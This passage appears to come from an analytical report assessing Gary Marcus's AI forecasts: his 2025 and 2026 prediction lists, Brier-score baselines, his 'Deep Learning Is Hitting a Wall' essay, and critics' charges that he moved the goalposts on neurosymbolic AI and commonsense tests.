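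Another candidate is the seventeenth entry, in which Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3. He reviewed all three the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. People were amazed, as he had expected, and could not try the model themselves. He had also seen no evidence that o3 worked reliably on open-ended problems, as opposed to mathematics, coding and puzzles. So at least one part of this entry had come true before 2025 began. The part about access was correct in December 2024 but out of date by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. A grader could call the entry one hit, three hits, or two hits and a miss.

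These are guesses. A reader who wants to check the figure of sixteen has to make them because Marcus did not name the failed prediction.

### What outsiders graded

Outside grades for the 2025 list are scattered. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of the LessWrong series that began with *2023 in AI predictions*, covers one of the 25 items, the forecast about the Brundage tasks. Taylor marked it correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but not four of the ten.

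In the same post, Taylor evaluated twelve predictions about 2025 from various people. Ten were false, mostly false or likely false, one was partially correct, and only Marcus's was correct outright. Nearly all the failures came from people who had expected too much of AI. The clearest exception was Taylor's own 2023 forecast that AI would still fail at some word puzzles that are easy for humans. Taylor warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Marcus was therefore being compared with few cautious forecasters.

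The investment firm Radical Ventures wrote at the end of 2025 that none of the new agents that browse the web for a user had seen serious mainstream adoption. They looked good in demonstrations but did not always work reliably enough for everyday use. This supports Marcus on agents, and it is useful evidence because AI investors have good reason to hope such products succeed. However, it covers consumer products and not coding agents, the area where he could most easily be wrong. His exception for "very narrow use cases" may or may not cover programming.

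AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest kept by a site that tracks public forecasts about AI, lists two later reports relevant to the predictions about jobs. An August 2026 article found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. A Stanford study found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell 19 percent relative to less exposed occupations. This decline is compatible with Marcus's limit of 10 percent because it concerns one age group in some occupations, but it suggests that a limit for the whole workforce was too loose to detect the effect people were worried about.

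### The eight predictions outside the count

Marcus could reasonably report his high-confidence predictions separately, since he had labelled them that way a year earlier. But he left out the rest, which were the predictions most likely to be wrong. The marks below are this report's own assessment, based on public evidence. Neither Marcus nor any of his auditors has endorsed them, and a reasonable grader could mark several of them differently.

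| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Little technical moat; US, Chinese and some European models converge | Medium | 0.5 |
| Few companies and fewer consumers adopt o3 at wide scale | Medium | 1 |
| Adoption of production-grade AI systems stays tentative | Medium | 1 |
| Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | Medium | 0 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still has trouble with physics | Medium | 1 |
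| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | 0.5 |
| A large cyberattack may well occur with generative AI as an important cause | Low | 0.5 |
| There could still be no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5.5 of 8** |

The forecast about valuations is the clearest failure. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $150 billion when Marcus wrote, and at $500 billion by October 2025. Marcus tacitly conceded this in his December post, where he wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall". He could fairly answer that "could well be" committed him to very little, but then the prediction could not earn him credit either. His best evidence is Oracle, whose share price surged in September 2025 over its deal with OpenAI and then began a long decline. One company's fall does not make the forecast right when the leading model developers were tripling in value.

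Marcus's prediction that use of o3 would be limited looks better than his reasoning. He expected the price to put people off, and had seen an estimate that a single call to the system might cost $1,000. OpenAI sold the model for far less, then cut the price by 80 percent in June 2025. Use still remained limited. Sam Altman said in August that before GPT-5 arrived, about 7 percent of subscribers to ChatGPT's main paid plan and less than 1 percent of free users used any reasoning model on a given day. Many of the others may never have opened the menu for choosing a model. The prediction counts as correct because it matches the outcome, but a stricter grader could give it half credit because Marcus also named a cause.

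Marcus may have left out a success in his cyberattack prediction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company described this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. That is close to Marcus's wording, though it is doubtful that the attack was "large-scale", since only a handful of the intrusions worked. Brundage had forecast a much more serious incident for the same year, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, and Taylor judged that forecast likely false. Marcus should get the full point if the grader measures scale by the reach of the operation, and nothing if the grader measures it by harm.

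The last forecast was correct under Marcus's definition, even though OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025. His definition required a community consensus that the model was a huge leap, and there was none. Marcus called the model underwhelming, and many people who admire OpenAI were also disappointed. The main argument against him is that reviewers in August 2025 compared GPT-5 with o3 and its other recent predecessors, which made the step look small. The step was much larger compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Marcus did not say which comparison he meant, but unlike in March 2024, he had put his standard in writing beforehand, and a fair grader should use it.

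The remaining four predictions need less argument. Taylor's post contains some evidence that the United States and China converged. DeepSeek's V3.2, a Chinese model from the last quarter of 2025, scored about as well as o3 on an independent index. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in July 2026 Marcus thought China had all but caught up and that his warnings about moats had basically come true. But he had also predicted that some European systems would reach roughly the same level, and Mistral, the strongest European developer, was still behind the leaders at the end of 2025. When OpenAI launched the second version of Sora in September 2025, it acknowledged that the model still made plenty of mistakes.

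The MIT report on pilot projects fits this adoption forecast better than the one for 2024, because Marcus now referred explicitly to production systems operating at scale. Some evidence counts against the forecast. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, grading her own 2025 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that she had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. But that revenue could have come from chatbot subscriptions and experiments as well as from finished systems.

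Marcus has advocated for decades for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules and symbols. He predicted that it would become "much more prominent" and reported in December that it was "starting to rise", a weaker claim. Whether the prediction came true also depends on whether a language model that writes and runs code counts as neurosymbolic.

If we accept the sixteen hits Marcus gave himself, adding these 5.5 points gives 21.5 out of 25, or 86 percent. Giving no credit for the three half marks lowers this to 80 percent, and giving full credit raises it to 92. Counting all 25 predictions instead of 17 therefore lowers his score by between two and fourteen percentage points, and even the lowest figure is respectable. Omitting the other eight predictions mainly hides whether his confidence labels meant anything. On these marks they did, since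 he was right on 94 percent of the high-confidence predictions and 67 percent of the medium ones. There are too few low-confidence predictions to judge, with only two.

### Did he predict only that things would stay the same?

In nine of the seventeen high-confidence predictions, Marcus wrote that something would "continue": modest profits, hallucinations haunting generative AI, copyright lawsuits throughout the year. Most status-quo predictions like these come true over twelve months. Several large copyright cases were already before the courts in January 2025, and courts rarely finish such cases quickly. The lawsuit prediction would have failed only if all of those cases had ended within the year and nobody had filed another.

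In the comments under the list, a reader made the same complaint more playfully by rewriting the predictions as though Marcus were an AI enthusiast. "We will not see AGI this year" became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!" The forecast that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, and probably less than 5, became a forecast that it could replace up to 5 percent of workers and possibly even 10. The prediction that driverless cars would be limited to a modest number of cities became one that they would be in several cities. A second reader preferred this wording to the original.

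This reader tried to keep the facts and change only the mood, unlike Habryka with the inversion test. If an enthusiast and a skeptic could both make the same forecast, its success is not evidence for either of them. The workforce prediction fails this check badly, because Marcus would have been right if AI had replaced nobody and also if it had caused the worst employment crisis in decades. Another commenter pointed out that losing 5 to 10 percent of jobs in a single year would be massive, and a third asked whether the range also included zero.

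But the rewriting covers only 14 of the 25 predictions. It drops the ones about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors, which are hard to restate as good news. It also changes the meaning of some that it includes. That AGI will not arrive in 2025 does not imply that it could arrive in 2026, and "real potential" for a GPT-5-level model is close to the reverse of what Marcus wrote. The predictions that the reader had to change to make them cheerful were ones an enthusiast would have disputed.

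The best reply on Marcus's behalf is that influential people were publicly predicting the end of the status quo. He introduced his list as an answer to Musk's guess that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Twelve days before the list appeared, Goldman (2024) asked in the headline of *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* whether o3 was AGI. Taylor's collection has more examples. One forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, during 2025. Another was willing to bet up to $100,000 on a form of AGI by the end of the year. In 2025, an enthusiast wrote that the agent Manus needed about six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

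AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed, including Musk's forecast and Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Marcus had contradicted both in his high-confidence list.

The reply shows that the predictions were relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they were difficult, because Musk's guess was far from a typical expert's. Suppose Musk's "probably" meant 60 percent and an ordinary careful forecaster gave the same event 3 percent. Marcus did far better than Musk, but so did the forecaster, whose scoring penalty would have been tiny by comparison. Readers who took Musk seriously in January 2025 could learn something useful from Marcus's prediction that AGI was not about to arrive, but those who already ignored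 Musk learned little from it.

Status-quo predictions can also fail, as AI revenue showed in 2025. Cotra had overestimated AI benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue, which she noted was the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Marcus avoided that error because he forecast profits rather than revenue. If he had predicted that sales would stay modest, he would have had a second miss.

### Sixteen out of seventeen against a baseline

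How much credit a forecaster deserves for a string of safe-looking predictions is partly a mathematical question. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities somebody gave and what happened:

B = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. To find out whether a score is any good, one works out what some simple alternative would have scored on the same questions. That alternative is the baseline, and its score is B_ref. Skill is then:

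skill = 1 − B/B_ref

A positive number means that the forecaster beat the baseline, zero means a tie, and a negative number means that the baseline did better.

Marcus gave no percentages in 2025, so any calculation needs an assumption. If "high confidence" meant 100 percent for all seventeen predictions, each of the sixteen hits scores 0 and the miss scores 1, so B is 1/17, or about 0.059.

If a well-informed observer had given each prediction a 95 percent chance, each hit would add 0.05², or 0.0025, to the observer's total, and the miss would add 0.95², or 0.9025. Dividing the total of 0.9425 by 17 gives a B_ref of about 0.055. Marcus's skill is then about −0.06, slightly worse than the observer's. If the observer had instead given each prediction an 80 percent chance, each hit would add 0.04 and the miss 0.64, for a total of 1.28. B_ref is then about 0.075, and Marcus's skill is about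 +0.22.

A score of sixteen out of seventeen can therefore reflect no skill or a fair amount of it, depending on how likely the predictions already seemed. On these assumptions, the dividing line is an average probability of about 88 percent. If sensible people in January 2025 thought the average prediction was likelier than that, Marcus added nothing to what they already believed.

Treating "high confidence" as certainty is harsh, since hardly anyone means 100 percent by it. At 95 percent, Marcus would tie with the first observer and reach about +0.26 against the second. Giving every item the same baseline is a more serious simplification, because continued copyright lawsuits were much more likely than continued unreliability in agents. If ten of the predictions had a baseline of 99 percent and seven had 70 percent, and Marcus is again scored at 100 percent, his skill is about +0.03 if his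 miss was one of the seven riskier predictions. It rises to about +0.38 if the miss was one of the ten safer ones, because the observer was also nearly certain of those. So even with baseline odds for every prediction, nobody can work out his skill without knowing which one failed.

Luck also affects the score. If each of seventeen unrelated predictions has an 85 percent chance of coming true, a forecaster will get at least sixteen right about one time in four. Marcus's predictions were also closely related, so the list contains fewer than seventeen independent tests. Reliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are aspects of much the same problem, and a breakthrough on one would probably have made all three predictions wrong, along with the forecast about agents.

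Nobody collected baseline odds for the whole list at the time. Marcus directed readers to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where people could record their expectations in advance, but its questions about benchmark scores, risk levels, revenue and public attention overlap little with his predictions. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* offers a rough guide for the Brundage tasks, with 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. However, the bet runs two years longer than the 2025 prediction, so its odds do not apply directly. If 83 percent did apply to all seventeen items, his skill would be about +0.13.

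Other people have found simpler ways to allow for difficulty. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a post on LessWrong, discusses ten forecasts for 2026 from the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field. Its author had a language model estimate how many would come true. The expected score was 3.1, so five out of ten would deserve praise. By that standard, 94 percent on an easy list can be a weaker result than 50 percent on a hard one. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a similar correction to ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI models' forecasts. The institute first ranked forecasters by ordinary Brier scores, then switched to a method that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each one answered.

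### The list for 2026

Marcus published his list for 2026 along with the grade of sixteen out of seventeen for his 2025 predictions. The new list is much shorter. He announced "six or seven predictions" and gave no confidence levels. He usually grades his lists around New Year, so the verdicts available in early December 2026 cover only individual predictions.

Marcus began by repeating that AGI would not arrive, this time in either 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still disagree in public. Within nine months, people were contesting the prediction again. In September 2026 Marcus himself quoted Musk's new forecast of superhuman digital AI by the end of 2027. He also quoted Altman, who told *TIME* that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence but now thought it might happen. Marcus's prediction remains open until the end of 2027.

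Marcus also expected humanoid robots for the home to be "all demo and very little product". In September he asked Rodney Brooks, who answered that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near even 1 percent as productive as a human. That agrees with the forecast, but Brooks is a fellow skeptic whom Marcus had cited when making it.

The financial prediction was that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. On 16 November 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the bubble looked to have popped. Oracle had fallen about 61 percent since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025, and technology shares were dropping sharply after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned. Marcus can claim to have expected a fall but not its trigger, since he had written a week earlier that he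 had foreseen none of the Huang affair.

Marcus also allowed for valuations to rise before they fell, so no rise can refute the forecast. Graders can't score it until people settle on how they remember 2025.

His political forecast has done better. Marcus predicted that the backlash against generative AI would grow and that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* confirms that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue. It gives only partial credit to the report's own similar forecast, which also predicted an effect on the election results. Marcus made the easier claim, so he earns full credit.

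He added that President Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, which could hardly be marked wrong because it has no deadline. According to Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026*, Marcus gave a deadline in *Politico Magazine*, writing that Trump would have begun to distance himself from his aggressively pro-industry AI policies by the end of 2026. Outsiders have begun to set their own terms for grading Marcus. A user of the prediction-market site Manifold has written resolution criteria for the 2026 list. The creator of a separate market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 plans to settle it by general consensus, having found Marcus's grades for 2024 "somewhat debatable".

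Marcus's last prediction was that the others on the list would be less accurate than those for 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas and therefore harder to predict, which he called a happy reason. This was modest next to a score of 94 percent, but it also protects him, since a poor result would confirm one of his forecasts. There are only six other predictions, so a single miss would lower his score on them to 83 percent, and the last prediction fails only if all six come true. If each had an independent 90 percent chance, all six would come true slightly more than half the time.

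## The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, and the charge of moved goalposts

Marcus's best-known forecast is older than both of these lists. It comes from his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the magazine Nautilus published on 10 March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT came out. Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples, and nearly every prominent AI system depends on it. Critics have quoted the title back at Marcus ever since, usually when a system does something new, and he usually replies that they have misread the essay. Both sides have a point, because the essay and its title support at least three predictions, and some have held up much better than others.

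### Three predictions in one essay

The scaling prediction is that making language models bigger will bring smaller and smaller gains. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found "scaling laws", regular relationships between how well a model predicts text and its size, data and computing power. Marcus objected that these were only observed trends, which might fade as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, where extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

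The reliability prediction is that neural networks alone will not become trustworthy. Marcus argued that they work well on cases similar to their training examples but do poorly on unusual ones. For example, he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. His remedy was neurosymbolic, or hybrid, AI, which combines neural networks with the rule-based processing used in algebra and ordinary software. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for any value of y, including values nobody has tried. Marcus expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. His most recent evidence was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

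The stall prediction, that progress in AI will stop or slow sharply, comes mostly from the essay's title. Marcus ended the essay by saying he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were becoming more open to hybrids. Anyone who finished it would have expected progress to continue through a different approach. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus said he would raise the same concerns again and stressed that progress had not come in all directions.

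Marcus can't completely disown the stall prediction, though. In December 2024, he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he had "often speculated" that the acceleration of 2019 to 2023 might slow down for five years.

### "Confirmed" by insiders and headlines

In his January 2025 review, Marcus wrote that his scaling prediction appeared "to have been confirmed in November and December", based on comments from many industry insiders. He had already made this claim in a November post headed *CONFIRMED*. There he cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that companies were adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvements. He also cited Amir Efrati of the trade journal The Information, who reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model showed that progress in the GPT series was slowing.

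In the January review, Marcus also reworded the prediction, describing it as a forecast that pure scaling would "eventually start to run out". The essay's key sentence uses "already" twice and never uses "eventually". A forecast that scaling will run out eventually has no deadline, and many enthusiasts would accept it. Grading the essay by the new wording reinterprets it, though only slightly, since the original also included "may" and "perhaps".

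Marcus noted in the same review that talk of AI "hitting a wall" had spread to CNN, The Verge and the *Wall Street Journal*. He listed this separately from the scaling prediction, so he may only have been claiming influence. The spread of the phrase is very weak evidence that deep learning had hit a wall. *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) traces the articles of late 2024 to a few reports that bigger models were bringing diminishing returns. Those reports may have been right, but a dozen outlets repeating them did not provide independent confirmation. Lovely, a journalist, had used the phrase in a headline that November without realising that it came from Marcus, so a writer could spread it without having an opinion on his essay.

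The phrase returned in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Lovely counts at least three supposed walls in headlines since 2022, while nearly every measure of AI capability kept rising steeply. He suspects editors find a halt more newsworthy than steady growth.

The insiders' statements are better evidence than the headlines, particularly when their companies had spent heavily on scaling. But Marcus's summary of those statements supports only part of his case. He reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had repeated almost word for word Marcus's point that scaling laws are empirical generalisations and not laws of physics, though someone can believe that and still expect the trend to last another ten years.

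### When did the returns diminish?

Whether the scaling prediction was right depends first on what "diminishing returns" means. In Kaplan's results, the error a model makes in predicting text (its loss, L) falls as a power of the computing used to train it (C), roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Another 11 percent reduction requires ten times as much computing again. In this sense, the enthusiasts' own equation showed diminishing returns from the start. Marcus must have meant something stronger, either that progress would fall below this trend or that a lower loss would stop producing noticeably more capable models.

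On that reading, he was too early. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an early 2025 post that declared the essay vindicated, Marcus accepted that there had been "one more huge advance" since he wrote it, and added that he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps were coming. The essay did not name a number, so this is fair to the text, but few people who read "already" in it would have guessed that the biggest advance so far was a few months away.

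Marcus's later writing puts the slowdown more than two years after the essay. In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 opinion piece in The New York Times, he wrote that scaling had "worked for a while" but had started to falter over the previous year. His examples were Meta's Llama 4 and Elon Musk's Grok 4, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was, in his view, only moderately better. Even in December 2024, he was ready to bet that returns would diminish "now or very soon". This is the off-on-timing defence that Tetlock found among political experts, and it deserves some credit here because developers did start looking for other methods.

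Another restatement drops the date. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and he told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't. The essay does contain that argument. But a method can keep improving for many years without producing AGI, so evidence that disproved the claim about returns would not disprove this version.

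The scaling prediction seems to deserve partial credit. It is hard to grade more firmly because the leading developers have stopped relying on scale alone. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1, released in September 2024, with rewards for concrete results such as a solved maths problem. Marcus argues that the need for such new techniques supports his prediction, while critics say the techniques' success counts against him because o1 is still a large neural network trained on text.

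### Progress did not stall

Lovely explains how so many reports of a wall could be accurate while AI kept improving. Any single technique tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Overall progress can continue if researchers keep switching to new techniques as old ones level off. He compares this to Moore's law, which people declared finished for decades, often correctly identifying a physical limit that engineers then found a way around. Marcus used Moore's law in 2022 to argue that such trends end. Both are right about Moore's law, which lasted half a century and has now slowed, so the comparison doesn't show when AI will slow down.

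A prediction that AI progress would stall after March 2022 was wrong. De Toffoli and Duede list the main mathematical results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, followed in October by hundreds of solutions to other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

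The results also bear on a weakness Marcus named in the essay, that deep learning on its own struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". He quoted Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru's description of language models as "stochastic parrots". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the title of his post on the proof, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and later had to explain the irony to annoyed readers.

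In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were drawing the wrong lessons from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also depended on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the achievement to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which amazed everybody but led to little else.

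Some of these points hold up better than others. Alpöge did guide the work, but he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Marcus called the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which is still inelegant. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code through several proof-checkers within a day and found every step valid.

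The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and documents. His point about checking is stronger. A system can discard its mistakes if it can test each step automatically, which isn't possible when it is negotiating a contract. That is a reason to expect uneven progress, which is a weaker claim than that deep learning is hitting a wall.

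### Did hybrid AI win?

Marcus regards the systems of 2025 and 2026 as proof of the essay's reliability prediction. He argues that developers found language models alone were not enough and so attached them to symbolic tools. For example, models now run computer code to get exact answers, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 learned partly from a rule-based reward system. He made this argument in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a July 2025 essay, and again in 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which he called the biggest advance in AI since the language model. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford mocked the "wall" in May 2026, Marcus (2026) replied on X that neurosymbolic AI was "saving deep learning from hitting the wall", as he had said it would.

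Critics think Marcus has changed his claim. In the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter called ACCount36 summed up his July 2025 essay as arguing that language models that can use the programming language Python do better than those that can't, that Python is symbolic, and that Marcus was therefore right all along. By that standard, ACCount36 wrote, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. Another commenter complained that Marcus used to say language models were the wrong approach and now said only that they needed a code interpreter. Someone else defended him by quoting a 2018 paper in which he described deep learning as one tool among many and said there was no need to abandon it.

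Marcus's earlier texts are mostly evidence against the charge that he reinterpreted his claim. In the 2022 essay he already counted as hybrids both AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a classical search method, and the protein-folding system AlphaFold2. He also wrote that virtually all software works by manipulating symbols, and a language model that writes and runs programs easily fits that definition. He has also said that he does not see the labs' use of such tools as a failure on their part.

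But such a broad definition makes the prediction very easy to fulfil. AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, so hybrids had succeeded well before the essay. Readers of the Claude Code post made the same complaint. Marcus had been excited by a function in the program's leaked source code that had 3,167 lines and 486 branching points, and he took it as a sign of symbolic AI. Several programmers replied that it was ordinary, rather badly written software. One of them said that if it was neurosymbolic, so was checking a password when somebody logs in to ChatGPT. Marcus replied that he saw it as an important step with many more to go.

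A harder test is whether neural networks need symbolic help to reason well. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which worked in a formal language, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Marcus (2024) took it as a model for the field in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. A year later an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard "devoid of any external aids", according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. So the system without symbolic tools did better than the hybrid had. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the reliability prediction, but it covers only one contest. The quoted phrase also describes only how the model took the test, and doesn't rule out that OpenAI used automatic checking during training,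 which Marcus would count as symbolic.

AI researchers also disagree about which part of a hybrid system matters more. According to The Decoder, Andrew Lampinen thinks Lean and mathematical notation are tools that an intelligent system learns to use, as people do, and that treating the symbolic part as the real intelligence gets things backwards. In a Nature article carried by Scientific American, Turing Award winner Richard Sutton said that adding hand-built symbolic elements was "probably a mistake". The Riemann proof fits Lampinen's view fairly well, since Claude produced the argument with Alpöge and Lean checked it. Nobody could have trusted 17 million lines without Lean, but it is hard to call the neural network a tiny part of that collaboration.

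Marcus now makes a narrower case. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling is not enough and that large models still struggle with reliable symbolic reasoning, which scientists can test. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), a post from 13 November, he turned to economics. He allowed that reliability may be improving but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He may be right, but this is a different claim from his 2022 complaint that larger models were no more trustworthy.

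### The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

The charge that Marcus moves the goalposts rests mainly on his lists of failed tests. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in January 2020 in the online AI magazine The Gradient, he gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple passages to continue. When a passage said that somebody had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued a passage about someone who grew up in Hamburg by saying that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

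GPT-3 appeared a few months later, and Marcus wrote a new list with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article in MIT Technology Review, included six failures, each from a different kind of reasoning. In the most famous one, the prompt described a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that more data made for more fluent language but did "not make for trustworthy intelligence".

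In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had just made a bet about image generators, put many of the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3. He also tried variations to check that OpenAI had not taught the model the published answers (Alexander 2022, *My Bet*). Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a LessWrong user gave it all fifteen questions Alexander had used.

| Questions | Model that failed them | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
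|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from January 2020 | GPT-2 | 5 to 7 right | 9 right |
| Six from August 2020 | GPT-3 | 4.5 right | 6 right |

Alexander described a cycle in which each bigger model passes the old tests and the objectors, especially Marcus, find slightly harder ones. He did not think this proved Marcus wrong, because a 1960s chatbot could learn to track a conversation's length and still have nothing like human intelligence. But he complained that none of the published failures had identified the missing ingredient.

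The lists exaggerate both the failures and the later progress. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, gives the results of all 157 tests: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They ran most questions at two settings, one that always gave GPT-3's most probable answer and one that allowed some randomness. At least two of the six printed failures were successes at the other setting. Asked how to get a wide table through a doorway, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half at one setting and taking the table apart at the other. This supports the charge that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it was unable to produce a sensible way to move a table.

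Marcus and Davis had also tried their questions on a game powered by GPT-3 and thrown out those it answered sensibly. Because different models fail on different questions, a later model will look better on questions chosen this way even if it is no more capable. This can explain part of the improvement Alexander found, but not GPT-4's perfect score. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of fifteen unrelated questions correctly would get them all right about once in 33,000 attempts.

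GPT-4's training data may also have included the answers. One LessWrong commenter doubted this, saying that the articles online contained GPT-3's mistakes and no better continuations, but Marcus and Davis had explained in print how to get the table through the door. Other users changed the wording of a few questions and GPT-4 still answered them correctly. This is evidence against simple memorisation, though a few informal trials can't rule it out.

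### Todd's complaint about the free version

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and careers, made a somewhat different accusation in his 2025 LessWrong post "Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do". Marcus had given ChatGPT a series of simple tasks, found mistakes and called belief in imminent AGI an example of the madness of crowds. One task was to make a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, sorted by income. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that did not reason step by step.

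Todd gave the same job to o1, which he could use for $20 a month. GPT-4o had left out several states, but o1 listed all 50 and then added a column for population density without obvious trouble. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the name of each Canadian province. Todd, who said he was running out of patience, asked for the number in each state's name instead, and that worked too. He expected some errors in the data, as there would be if a human assistant had done the job. He agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

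Todd accused Marcus of testing an old model and drawing conclusions about the whole field. Strictly, this is not a case of moved goalposts, since counting vowels is no harder than counting trophies. Marcus's results were fair evidence about the product most people used at the time, but poor evidence about how close AI was to AGI, because judging that required testing the best model available.

Commenters disagreed about whether Marcus was acting in bad faith. One had found that Marcus would admit a mistake and often change his mind if the person pointing it out did not attack him, and thought posts like Todd's made this less likely. Another had tried three or four times to discuss things with him in good faith, but found his replies frustrating and thought them dishonest. The first commenter had also seen Marcus refuse to change his position but did not consider this bad faith, and suspected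 that the two of them were using the term differently. Todd said he had been unsure after publishing whether the post was a good idea. He and Marcus had since talked on Twitter and "smoothed things over a bit".

One commenter imagined Marcus saying that AI had solved only five of the six Millennium Prize Problems and would need a new approach for the last one. Less than two years later, AI had solved two of them. Marcus's response to the Riemann proof was more generous than the commenter had joked it would be, though he said the proof did not mean AGI had arrived.

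### A sample of errors, or a moving target?

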